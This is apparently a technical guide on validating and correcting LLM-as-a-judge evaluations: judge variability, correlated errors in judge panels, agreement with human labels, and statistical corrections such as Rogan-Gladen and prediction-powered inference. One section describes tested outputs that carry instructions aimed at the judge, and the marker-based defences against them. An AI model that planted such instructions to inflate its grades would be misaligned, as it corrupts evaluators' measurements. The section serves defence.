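Even a small update to the judge can change a ranking. Switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed about 5 of the 45 pairs on Arena-Hard.

More judges will soon need replacing, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Several of the studies described earlier used GPT-4o as the judge, so researchers who want to repeat them exactly have about six weeks left. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but according to its list, it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

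A team can prepare for a change of judge by storing its outputs and scoring them with both the old and new judges while both are available. If the old judge gives last month's outputs 0.81 and the new one 0.76, a score of 0.77 from the new judge next month is probably not a decline. The comparison shows how the judges differ on those outputs, but not which is closer to human opinion.

Each reported score needs a record of the judge's exact version, its settings, the template, the score map, the library version and the number of missing verdicts, so that later scores can be compared with it. A name such as "GPT-5" isn't enough if the provider offers a dated version. Even a dated version doesn't hold everything constant, since the provider can change how it runs the model without changing the name.

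### The same judge, twice

By default, Inspect uses the provider's settings for the judge. These often include a temperature of 1 and no fixed seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable), so verdicts on borderline outputs can change from run to run. UK AISI recommends setting the temperature to 0 and fixing a seed, where the model accepts them.

Many current models restrict the temperature setting. GPT-6 Luna reasons by default, and when an OpenAI model is reasoning, Inspect drops the temperature setting and gives a warning. The developer can turn reasoning off to use a temperature of 0, but the judge may then be less accurate. The OpenAI interface that Inspect uses for GPT-5 and later doesn't accept a seed either. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing patient details from medical notes, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also rejects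 the temperature setting when called through Amazon's Bedrock service.

Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more repeatable, but not completely. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. At the default temperature, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that task. At a temperature of 0, the figures for the two models were 2.8% and 7.9%. The paired answers were close in quality, which made the test demanding. Their order also varied between repeats, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for one position.

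Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each, keeping the order and the judge's version fixed and the temperature at 0. The chance that two runs disagreed on a comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Yagubyan's percentages aren't directly comparable with these. If a judge picks one answer nine times and the other once, Yagubyan's measure is 10%, but Ayyagari's is 20%, because 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree.

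Ayyagari suggests several causes without testing them. Providers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences can depend on what else is in the batch. Requests may also go to different hardware. One changed word early in a reply can then lead to a different argument and a different verdict.

Caching can hide this variation. Braintrust's gateway, for example, stores replies automatically, so a second run may return a copy of the first verdict. Ayyagari didn't turn caching off, so the true disagreement rates may be higher.

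The effect on an average score is usually modest. Suppose a judge always passes 140 of 200 outputs, always fails 20, and is equally likely to pass or fail each of the other 40. The average score over many runs is 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. But if a release gate requires at least 0.80, the same product will pass on only slightly more than half of the runs. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.7 percentage points.

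In Ayyagari's tests with Gemini as the judge, the top three models on Arena-Hard were the same in all ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published ranking. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict on a single pair of answers needed an average of 11 repeats to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Repeating the judge can't make up for a small set of test items, which caused more of the uncertainty in Ayyagari's rankings than variation between runs did.

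Repeating whole items in Inspect also reruns the tested model, so differences between runs can come from the model's answers as well as from the judge. A developer can measure the judge alone by rescoring stored outputs.

Long, open-ended judgments seem to vary most. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes six runs of a model marking 60 essay scripts at a temperature of 0. No script got the same total every time, and some totals varied by up to 15 marks out of 100. The model ranked the essays fairly consistently from run to run, but its rankings had almost no correlation with the human ones. Averaging more runs would have made its marks more consistent without making them more valid.

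### Panels of judges

Developers can also use several different judges and combine their verdicts. Inspect accepts a grade only if more than half the judges return it, and judges whose replies are unreadable still count toward the total. If three judges return "correct", "correct" and an unreadable reply, Inspect marks the item correct. If they return "correct", "incorrect" and an unreadable reply, Inspect leaves it unscored. Developers can choose to use the most common grade instead, which leaves fewer items unscored but may give an item a grade that only a minority of the judges returned.

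The case for panels rests on a simple calculation. If three judges each make errors on 10% of outputs, independently of each other, a majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The panel's error rate is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single judge. But some outputs, such as a confident false claim that sounds familiar, are likely to mislead every judge. In the table, each judge is still wrong 10% of the time, but some of its errors are on outputs that mislead all three judges, and the rest are independent.

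| Share of outputs that fool all three judges | Panel's error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% |
| 4% | 5.1% |
| 8% | 8.1% |

Voting can't correct an error that all the judges make, so in the last row the panel is hardly better than a single judge, though it costs three times as much.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven companies. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, about the same as in the middle row of the table. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

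effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and three to about 1.7. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% if the judges had erred independently. On another dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member scored 84.2%. However, a team needs human labels to find out which member is best.

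People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" are disputed cases. These cases don't explain most of the overlap, because the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent the overlap, and the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors were all cross-company pairs. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike.

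Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies the same problem in panels that judge facts without a reference, where every judge may accept the same false claim. It checks the riskiest accepted claims against outside evidence, which adds information that another vote from a similar model wouldn't.

### Instructions inside the graded text

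The tested model's output can contain instructions addressed to the judge. If the judge follows them, its verdict no longer measures the output's quality. This matters most when someone benefits from a high score, or when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts.

Inspect's default templates put markers containing a random eight-character code around the question, the criterion and the output. Inspect creates the code after the tested model finishes writing, so the output can't contain a forged marker with the right code. The templates tell the judge to treat any marker without the code as part of the text, and to treat the question and the output as material to grade rather than as instructions.

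Inspect also reads only the last grade in the judge's reply. The judge has instructions to end with its verdict, so a grade it quotes from the output while reasoning doesn't count.

These protections make the default prompts about 150 tokens longer. They also add a new code to each request, so no two prompts are identical and rescoring stored outputs may not reproduce the original grades. For the same reason, the software can't reuse cached verdicts, which is useful for measuring repeatability but makes repeated runs more expensive.

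Developers who write their own templates have to add the random code themselves, and a custom rule for finding the grade may not take the last grade. For older templates with fixed markers, Inspect alters any copies of those markers in the text. UK AISI calls this "only a partial defense", since it doesn't catch every variant and a judge may still misread an altered marker. Even with the random code, the judge still reads the output, and the software can't make it follow the template's instruction to treat that output as data.

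## Testing a judge against human labels

How well a judge appears to agree with human labels depends on which outputs a team picks, who labels them, and how often the team changes the template during testing.

### Choosing outputs and labeling them

Suppose a company wants a judge to catch its support chatbot's answers that invent company policies. The team first defines "invented policy" in enough detail for two people to apply the definition the same way. For example, it has to decide whether a made-up phone number counts, and whether a refund promise counts if it is true but appears nowhere in the company's documents. If the team leaves these cases open, each labeler will settle them differently, and so may the judge.

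The team then samples outputs from every system it plans to compare, such as the current chatbot and its proposed replacement, because the judge may catch one system's mistakes and miss another's. It should store these outputs so every version of the judge scores the same text. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* guide does this with the `echo` setting, which passes a stored answer to the judge instead of generating a new one.

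At least two people independently label each output without seeing the judge's verdicts. People who see a verdict first may go along with it, which makes the 87% agreement in *AfriGuard* hard to interpret.

The labelers also need to know the subject. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology graded 48 biology answers. Their grades differed from experts' grades by an average of 19% of the grading scale, while GPT-4.1's differed by 12%. The gap is uncertain because there were only three assistants, but their labels would have been a poor standard for testing GPT-4.1.

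Before testing the judge, the team measures how well the labelers agree. If they agree on only 75% of outputs, someone should read the other 25%. Some disagreements will be mistakes, and some will come from vague labeling instructions that the team can fix before relabeling. A third person can settle the rest, or the team can keep every label and use one of the methods for disputed labels described below.

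### Tuning on one part, testing on the rest

Next the team splits the labeled outputs into a development set and a holdout set. It runs the judge on the development set, reads the disagreements and adjusts the template as often as it likes. Then it runs the finished judge once on the holdout set and reports that result.

Promptfoo's guide recommends the same order. It suggests starting with 30 to 50 varied examples, refining the wording until agreement exceeds 90%, and then checking a holdout set. The order is right, but 30 to 50 examples are too few to measure agreement precisely. If a judge matches 36 of 40 labels, its agreement is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%.

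Refining until the figure passes 90% also favors lucky results. A judge that is right 85% of the time has about a 13% chance of matching at least 37 of 40 labels. If a team tried ten wordings, all 85% accurate and with unrelated errors, there would be about a 75% chance of at least one passing. A judge tends to make similar errors under similar wordings, so the real chance is lower, but the development figure will still usually be too high.

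The holdout set corrects for this only if it is large enough. Promptfoo warns that the wording is overfitted (too closely adapted to the development examples) if agreement is significantly lower on the holdout set than on the development set. With 40 examples in each set, a drop from 37 matches to 34 could easily be due to chance. If the team changes the template after seeing the holdout result, those examples become development data, so the next test needs newly labeled examples.

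Promptfoo also suggests running the holdout set every week and raising an alert if the average score moves by more than 0.1. Since the outputs are fixed, any change must come from the judge or its settings. But opposite changes cancel out in an average, so counting changed verdicts is a better check.

### How many bad outputs to label

The number of bad outputs in the labeled sample matters more than the total number of labels, because only the bad outputs are used to estimate specificity. Specificity here is the share of bad outputs that the judge marks as failing. The table shows how precise the estimate is when the judge catches 80% of the bad outputs in the sample.

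| Bad outputs labeled | Caught by the judge | 95% interval for specificity | Random outputs needed if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 100 |
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% | 250 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 500 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 2,000 |

A test on 10 bad outputs can't distinguish a judge that is close to guessing from one that is close to perfect. Fifty are enough to rule out a very weak judge, and 100 give a margin of about 8 points. If a team drew the 30 to 50 examples in Promptfoo's guide at random from a product that fails 10% of the time, only three to five would be bad outputs. The guide recommends a mix of successes, failures and edge cases, which helps, but even 25 failures leave an interval 30 points wide.

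Labeling 1,000 random outputs to find 100 bad ones is expensive. A team can reduce the cost by labeling a larger share of the outputs that the judge failed than of those it passed, as long as it corrects for this afterward. Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 outputs and fails 100. People label all 100 failed outputs and a random 100 of the passed ones, in shuffled order so that they can't tell which ones the judge failed. They find 60 bad outputs among the failed ones and 5 among the passed ones.

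Among the labeled outputs, the judge caught 60 of 65 bad ones, or 92%. But each passed output in the sample represents nine, so the 900 passed outputs probably contain about 45 bad ones, and the judge would have caught about 60 of 105, or 57%. This estimate is rough because it depends on just five bad outputs found among the passed ones. Anything from about 37% to 76% is plausible, so a team with time for more labels should label more passed outputs.

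### Agreement by class and by system

Even a large test can mislead if the team reports only overall agreement. In this invented example, people and a judge label 100 outputs from each of two systems:

| | System A | System B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs, by human label | 92 | 86 | 178 |
| Good outputs that the judge passed | 91 (99%) | 85 (99%) | 176 (99%) |
| Bad outputs, by human label | 8 | 14 | 22 |
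| Bad outputs that the judge failed | 6 (75%) | 2 (14%) | 8 (36%) |
| Agreement between judge and people | 97% | 87% | 92% |
| Score from human labels | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Score from the judge | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Overall agreement of 92% meets Promptfoo's target, but the judge passed 14 of the 22 bad outputs. It also ranked the systems in the wrong order, putting B ahead by four points when people preferred A by six.

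The cause, shown in the fourth row, is that the judge caught most of A's bad outputs but only two of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more confident. These counts are small, but a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If the team had tested the judge on A alone, it would have found 97% agreement and then used the judge to approve B.

### Comparing the judge with one more person

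When labelers disagree, there may be no single right label to compare the judge with. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing instead whether the judge matches the group about as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three labelers, here Ana, Ben and Carla:

1. Leave Ana out. For each output, calculate how well the judge's label matches Ben's and Carla's, and how well Ana's label matches them.
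2. Find the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than Ana's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat this for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it wins at least half of these comparisons, which means two out of three here.

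The margin allows for the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the labelers are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. Suppose the judge matches the other labelers better than Ana on 12 of 100 outputs, Ana does better on 18, and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 82% and Ana scores 88%. The judge wins this comparison if Ana is an expert, because the 6-point gap is clearly within 0.2, but not if she is a crowd worker, because the gap isn't clearly within 0.1. Passing the test therefore means the judge isn't worse than a person by more than the chosen margin.

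The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Adding four labeled examples to the prompt helped nearly every judge, while asking for step-by-step reasoning worsened results in 45% of cases. With a margin of 0.2, between 50 and 100 items were usually enough, and a margin of 0.1 required about twice as many.

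A result on SummEval, the set of rated news summaries used to test G-Eval, shows why agreement by class still matters. Mistral 7B's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, yet it scored higher than GPT-4o on the study's measure for comparing judges. Its advantage came from its ratings of consistency with the source text. People gave 89% of the summaries the top rating for consistency, and Mistral did so about as often, while the other models did so only about 30% of the time. A judge that gave every summary the top rating would match people 89% of the time. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

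The test also requires the same people to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, which suits teams that share the labeling among many people. Its software repeatedly draws a random sample of items and takes three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement before and after the replacement. The judge passes if the drop in agreement stays within a margin in at least 95% of the rounds.

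By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If the human annotators' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha can be as low as 0.56 and stay within the margin.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model could handle every type of data. When the judges reasoned step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The pass rate rises to 47% if each judge uses its best prompt for each dataset, but picking the best of up to five prompts on the same data inflates the rate, as repeated refinement does. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

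Whether a model passed depended heavily on the type of task. Every model that judged the sentiment of restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a dataset called Loneliness. People agreed almost perfectly on Loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with the best model lowered alpha to 0.61. High human agreement on a task therefore doesn't show that a judge can do it too.

The researchers could check the test itself on one image dataset because its right answers are known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test becomes meaningless when people barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when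 alpha is at least 0.2. The three people who compared jokes for *HumorRank* had an alpha of 0.42, which would meet that condition.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Both tests assume that each person gives one label per output. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that a single label discards information when a person considers more than one verdict reasonable.

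For example, suppose ten people label two comments, and each comment gets eight votes for "not toxic" and two for "toxic". For the first comment, all eight who chose "not toxic" think "toxic" would be wrong, but for the second, five of the eight would accept either verdict. If the form let people tick every verdict they found reasonable, two of ten would tick "toxic" for the first comment and seven of ten for the second. A site that hides comments when at least half its readers would find "toxic" a reasonable verdict should hide only the second, but it couldn't tell the two apart from single-choice labels.

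People and judges may also favor different verdicts in unclear cases. If people tend to choose "not toxic" when both verdicts seem reasonable and the judge tends to choose "toxic", the judge's agreement score drops because of choices that nobody would call wrong. A worse judge that happens to favor the same verdict as people can then get a higher score.

Alternatively, a team can ask labelers to tick every verdict they find reasonable, then calculate the share of labelers who accept each verdict for each output. The team gives each candidate judge the same instruction several times and calculates the same shares. It then picks the judge whose shares are closest to the labelers' and checks how often the judge's shares and the labelers' shares lead to the same decision, such as whether to hide a comment.

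A simpler option is to add a third choice for outputs where both verdicts are reasonable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, judges selected using one label per output with this choice were as good as those selected using three labels per output without it.

Their case study on toxic comments shows how much unclear cases can affect the results. The original data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so they had to assume how many people in that group would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on only 6%. When they assumed 30% would have, Mistral Small led by 84% to 55%. A judge that called nearly everything toxic would get the same results as Mistral, so Mistral's lead may be weak evidence of skill. Claude still had the higher ordinary agreement rate under both assumptions.

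A later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using single-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the new method. Since 31% is the largest gap, a team judging a fairly clear property can expect less benefit from the extra labeling.

### Deliberately wrong items

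A team can also test a judge on outputs that the team has made wrong on purpose. These need almost no labeling because the team already knows the right verdict.

Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, tested three judges. Each judge received a source text, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 0 to 100. The researchers then shuffled the words of some answers and replaced the source text of others with an unrelated one. Good judges should rate nearly all of these answers close to 0.

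| Judge | Average rating, ordinary items | Average rating, shuffled answer or wrong source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66 | 13 |

Mistral's ratings barely changed. Gemma did better on this test, but it still gave average ratings of 59 and 67 in two further tests with mismatched or garbled questions and answers.

A few of the high ratings were deserved. One item paired a text about a Czech party's election committee with a question about how bacteria produce human insulin. One model replied that the text doesn't contain the answer, and Gemma correctly gave that reply 100. But another model explained insulin production from its own knowledge, and Gemma gave this answer 95 even though the task was to answer from the text.

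Comparing judges with each other wouldn't reliably have exposed the problem. Ratings from Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano fell in the same third of the scale for 82% of ordinary answers and 85% of items with the question's words shuffled.

All three are small models by current standards, and a leading model would probably reject most garbled text. The same method works with subtler errors. The support team could take 30 answers that people labeled good and change one detail in each, such as a refund period or the name of a menu. The team should also include some answers known to be right, because a judge can score those too low. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 nano gave the experts' answers an average score of 45 and the models' answers 78.

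If the judge catches all 30 altered answers, its true miss rate for that kind of error is probably below 10%. The team should report this result separately from specificity, because real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### One rubric or separate criteria

Promptfoo advises splitting a complex standard among separate judges, for example one each for accuracy, completeness and tone. Its guide says single-purpose judges are more consistent but gives no measurements. Dev and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite and recommend a single rubric (a written grading guide) in a single prompt.

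Newer models had 9 to 25 percentage points less error than weaker judges that used the same single rubric, such as one fine-tuned from Llama 2. The paper credits the rubric for this reduction, but the comparison shows that the newer models graded better, not that one rubric works better than several criteria.

The study also directly compares using a single rubric with splitting it up. Experts had graded school essays, responses to harmful requests (from HarmBench), the biology answers mentioned above and attempts by AI agents to order DNA. For the essays and HarmBench responses, a model split the experts' rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and software combined the results using weights fitted to synthetic examples. For the biology answers and DNA-ordering attempts, the judge checked one required item at a time and software added up the points. Each cell gives the average error as a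 percentage of the scale, first with the single rubric and then with the rubric split up.

| Judge | Essays | HarmBench | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |
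| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

Splitting increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were the three smaller models on the biology answers, where a rubric could list up to 22 required items. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to track that many items at once. With only 48 answers, the gains for the two mini models could be chance, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's gain was large.

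The damage was greatest on HarmBench, where each expert decided only whether the model had carried out the harmful request. Splitting that decision into nine weighted parts probably gave partial credit to responses the experts had marked 0 or 1.

The conflict with Promptfoo's advice is smaller than it seems, because the RAND study measured how well a judge reproduces one overall expert grade. The experts had used the single rubric, so a judge with that rubric had the same instructions. The split versions also had to combine many small verdicts, and badly chosen weights can make the total wrong even if each verdict is right. Promptfoo's approach keeps each judge's result separate, so a developer can see whether accuracy or tone got worse. Nobody in the RAND study labeled the smaller criteria, so the study doesn't show whether the judges applied them well.

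A team should therefore start with its experts' rubric if it needs to reproduce an overall grade. If it needs to know what went wrong, it should use separate judges and collect separate human labels for each. It should be careful about combining the judges' verdicts into one pass or fail, because their wrong rejections add up, as they do when every claim in a summary has to pass.

### A good judge of one thing

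A judge can do well on one property and poorly on another, even for the same items. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on photographs of skin lesions, every model passed the tests for color features, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a more extreme case. The judge picks the better of two AI safety research proposals, and the benchmark compares its choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Yet models can be very accurate at checking answers against a reference, as in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. A team that has validated a factuality judge would therefore need new labels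 before using the same model to rank research plans.

A more capable model may not help. In November 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, Astra's result could be bad luck, but the rerun gives no evidence that newer models are better at this task.

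## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Once a team has estimated how often its judge passes good outputs and fails bad ones, it can estimate how many outputs are actually good. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on the estimated error rates, which may differ from one product to another.

### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Let p be the share of outputs that people would call good, and q the share that the judge passes. The judge passes good outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity (Se) and wrongly passes bad ones at a rate of 1 minus its specificity (Sp), so:

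q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms with p gives q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp). Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This formula comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the formula to correct it. The formula also recovers the true rate for the moderation scorer that flagged 3.87% of outputs when 1% were violations: (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.01.

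An imperfect judge overstates low scores and understates high ones. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, it passes 30% of outputs from a product that gets everything wrong and 90% from one that gets everything right. Its score is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. It also shrinks the difference between any two products' scores to 60% of its true size (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

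Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's index, or J. It equals the judge's pass rate on good outputs minus its pass rate on bad ones. If J is 0, the judge passes both at the same rate, so its score contains no information about quality and the formula divides by zero. If J is close to 0, the formula magnifies small errors in the judge's pass rate. The judge in the first section's table has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 20%, so its J is about 0.18, and an error of one point in its pass rate moves the corrected score by 5.6 points.

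The formula can also give impossible answers. A judge with a specificity of 0.70 should pass at least 30% of any large set of outputs. If it passes only 25% and its sensitivity is 0.95, the corrected score is −8%. Ausvet's online calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* warns that results below 0 or above 1 are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. A result slightly below 0 may be due to chance, but one far below 0 means the judge behaves differently on these outputs than it did in the test. Code that rounds negative results to 0 hides this difference.

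### How a correction can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, a judge prefers model A by three points, but it makes different errors on the two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 77% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| Corrected with A's error rates for both | 76.9% | 72.3% |

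A's corrected score is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.769, and B's is (0.77 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.814, so B is really the better model. The judge passes a larger share of both good and bad outputs from A than from B, so both kinds of error raise A's score relative to B's.

If the team had tested the judge only on A and used those rates for both models, A's lead would have grown from 3 points to 4.6. Using the same rates for both models cannot change their order as long as J is positive, because the formula subtracts the same number from each score and divides by the same number. The team needs human labels on outputs from both models to find out whether the judge has reversed their ranking.

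### A confidence interval for the corrected score

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies Rogan and Gladen's formula to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's pass rate and in its two error rates.

Suppose the judge passes 800 of 1,000 outputs from model A, and people label another 200 chosen at random. They call 154 of these good, and the judge passes 146 of them. They call the other 46 bad, and the judge fails 32. Sensitivity is then 94.8%, specificity is 69.6% and the corrected score is 77.0%. Its variance is approximately:

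[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the 1,000 test outputs, m₀ the 46 labeled bad ones and m₁ the 154 labeled good ones. With these numbers:

(0.000160 + 0.000243 + 0.000190) / 0.644² ≈ 0.00143

The square root is 0.038, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.4 points, so the 95% interval is 69.6% to 84.4%. The simple formula is unreliable for small samples, so the paper's full method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each labeled group, and about two of each to the test set. The full method also shifts the center slightly, and the interval becomes 69.0% to 84.3%.

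If the team treated every verdict as correct, it would report 80%, with an interval from 77.5% to 82.5%. That interval is narrow because it leaves out the judge's errors, and it doesn't contain the corrected score. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

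Judging more outputs narrows the margin only a little. Even with an unlimited test set, the margin in this example would still be 6.3 points, because the second and third terms depend only on the number of human labels.

Lee and colleagues also advise on how to divide a fixed number of labels between good and bad outputs. The team labels a small pilot set, such as ten of each, to get rough error rates, and then aims for:

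m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

It helps to label more good outputs when the pass rate is high, and more bad ones when the judge often passes bad outputs. In the example, the rule gives about 125 good outputs and 75 bad ones, which reduces the margin only from 7.4 to 7.1 points. The reduction is larger when one class is rare.

The difficulty is that a team can't tell whether an output is good or bad until a person labels it. The team can use outputs it labeled earlier, or label more of the outputs the judge marked as failing and weight the results, as in the previous section.

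### When people alone would do better

If the team used only the 200 human labels, it would get the same estimate, 77%, with a margin of 5.8 points. Adding the judge and correcting for its errors made the result less precise.

Lee and colleagues calculate when their method beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited test set. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favorable case, when half the outputs are good. At 90%, the method is better when between 17% and 83% of outputs are good, and at 95% the range is 6% to 94%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' responses, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

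### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists with many machine predictions and few careful measurements. For judges, the estimate is:

the judge's average score on the large set + the average of (human label − judge's score) on the labeled set

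In the example, the judge passes 80% of the 1,000 outputs. Of the 200 labeled outputs, it passes 160 and people pass 154, so the average difference is −6/200, or −3 percentage points. The estimate is 80% − 3 points = 77%.

The margin depends on how much the differences vary. The judge is too strict on 8 of the labeled outputs (a difference of +1), too lenient on 14 (−1) and right on 178 (0). The variance of these differences is 22/200 − 0.03² = 0.109, and the variance of the judge's verdicts on the large set is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The margin is:

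1.96 × √(0.109/200 + 0.16/1,000) = 0.052

PPI can also be less precise than human labels alone if the judge is weak. A later version, PPI++, prevents this in large samples by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

the human average on the labeled set + λ × (the judge's average on the large set − the judge's average on the labeled set)

The weight λ comes from the data. It is 0.59 in the example, and it approaches 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels. All the corrections give 77% here because the judge's pass rate happens to be 80% on both sets, but their margins differ:

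| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, ignoring its errors | 80% | 2.5 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 77% | 7.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 77% | 5.8 points |
| PPI | 77% | 5.2 points |
| PPI++ | 77% | 4.6 points |

Without a judge, people would have to label about 320 outputs instead of 200 to get a margin of 4.6 points. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar benefit on real data, where 100 labeled conversations plus a judge's verdicts were equivalent to 143 to 157 human labels.

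### What each method assumes

Standard PPI requires the labeled outputs to be a random sample from the same population as the large set. Rogan and Gladen's formula requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets, so the labeled set can contain a larger share of bad outputs.

If the team deliberately labels 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones, a judge with the same sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70 passes 95 + 30 = 125 of the 200, or 62.5%, while people pass 50%. PPI subtracts this 12.5-point difference from the judge's raw score of 80% and gets 67.5%, which is far too low. Rogan and Gladen's formula still gives 76.9%. The team can correct the PPI estimate by weighting the labeled outputs, but only if it knows how likely each output was to be selected.

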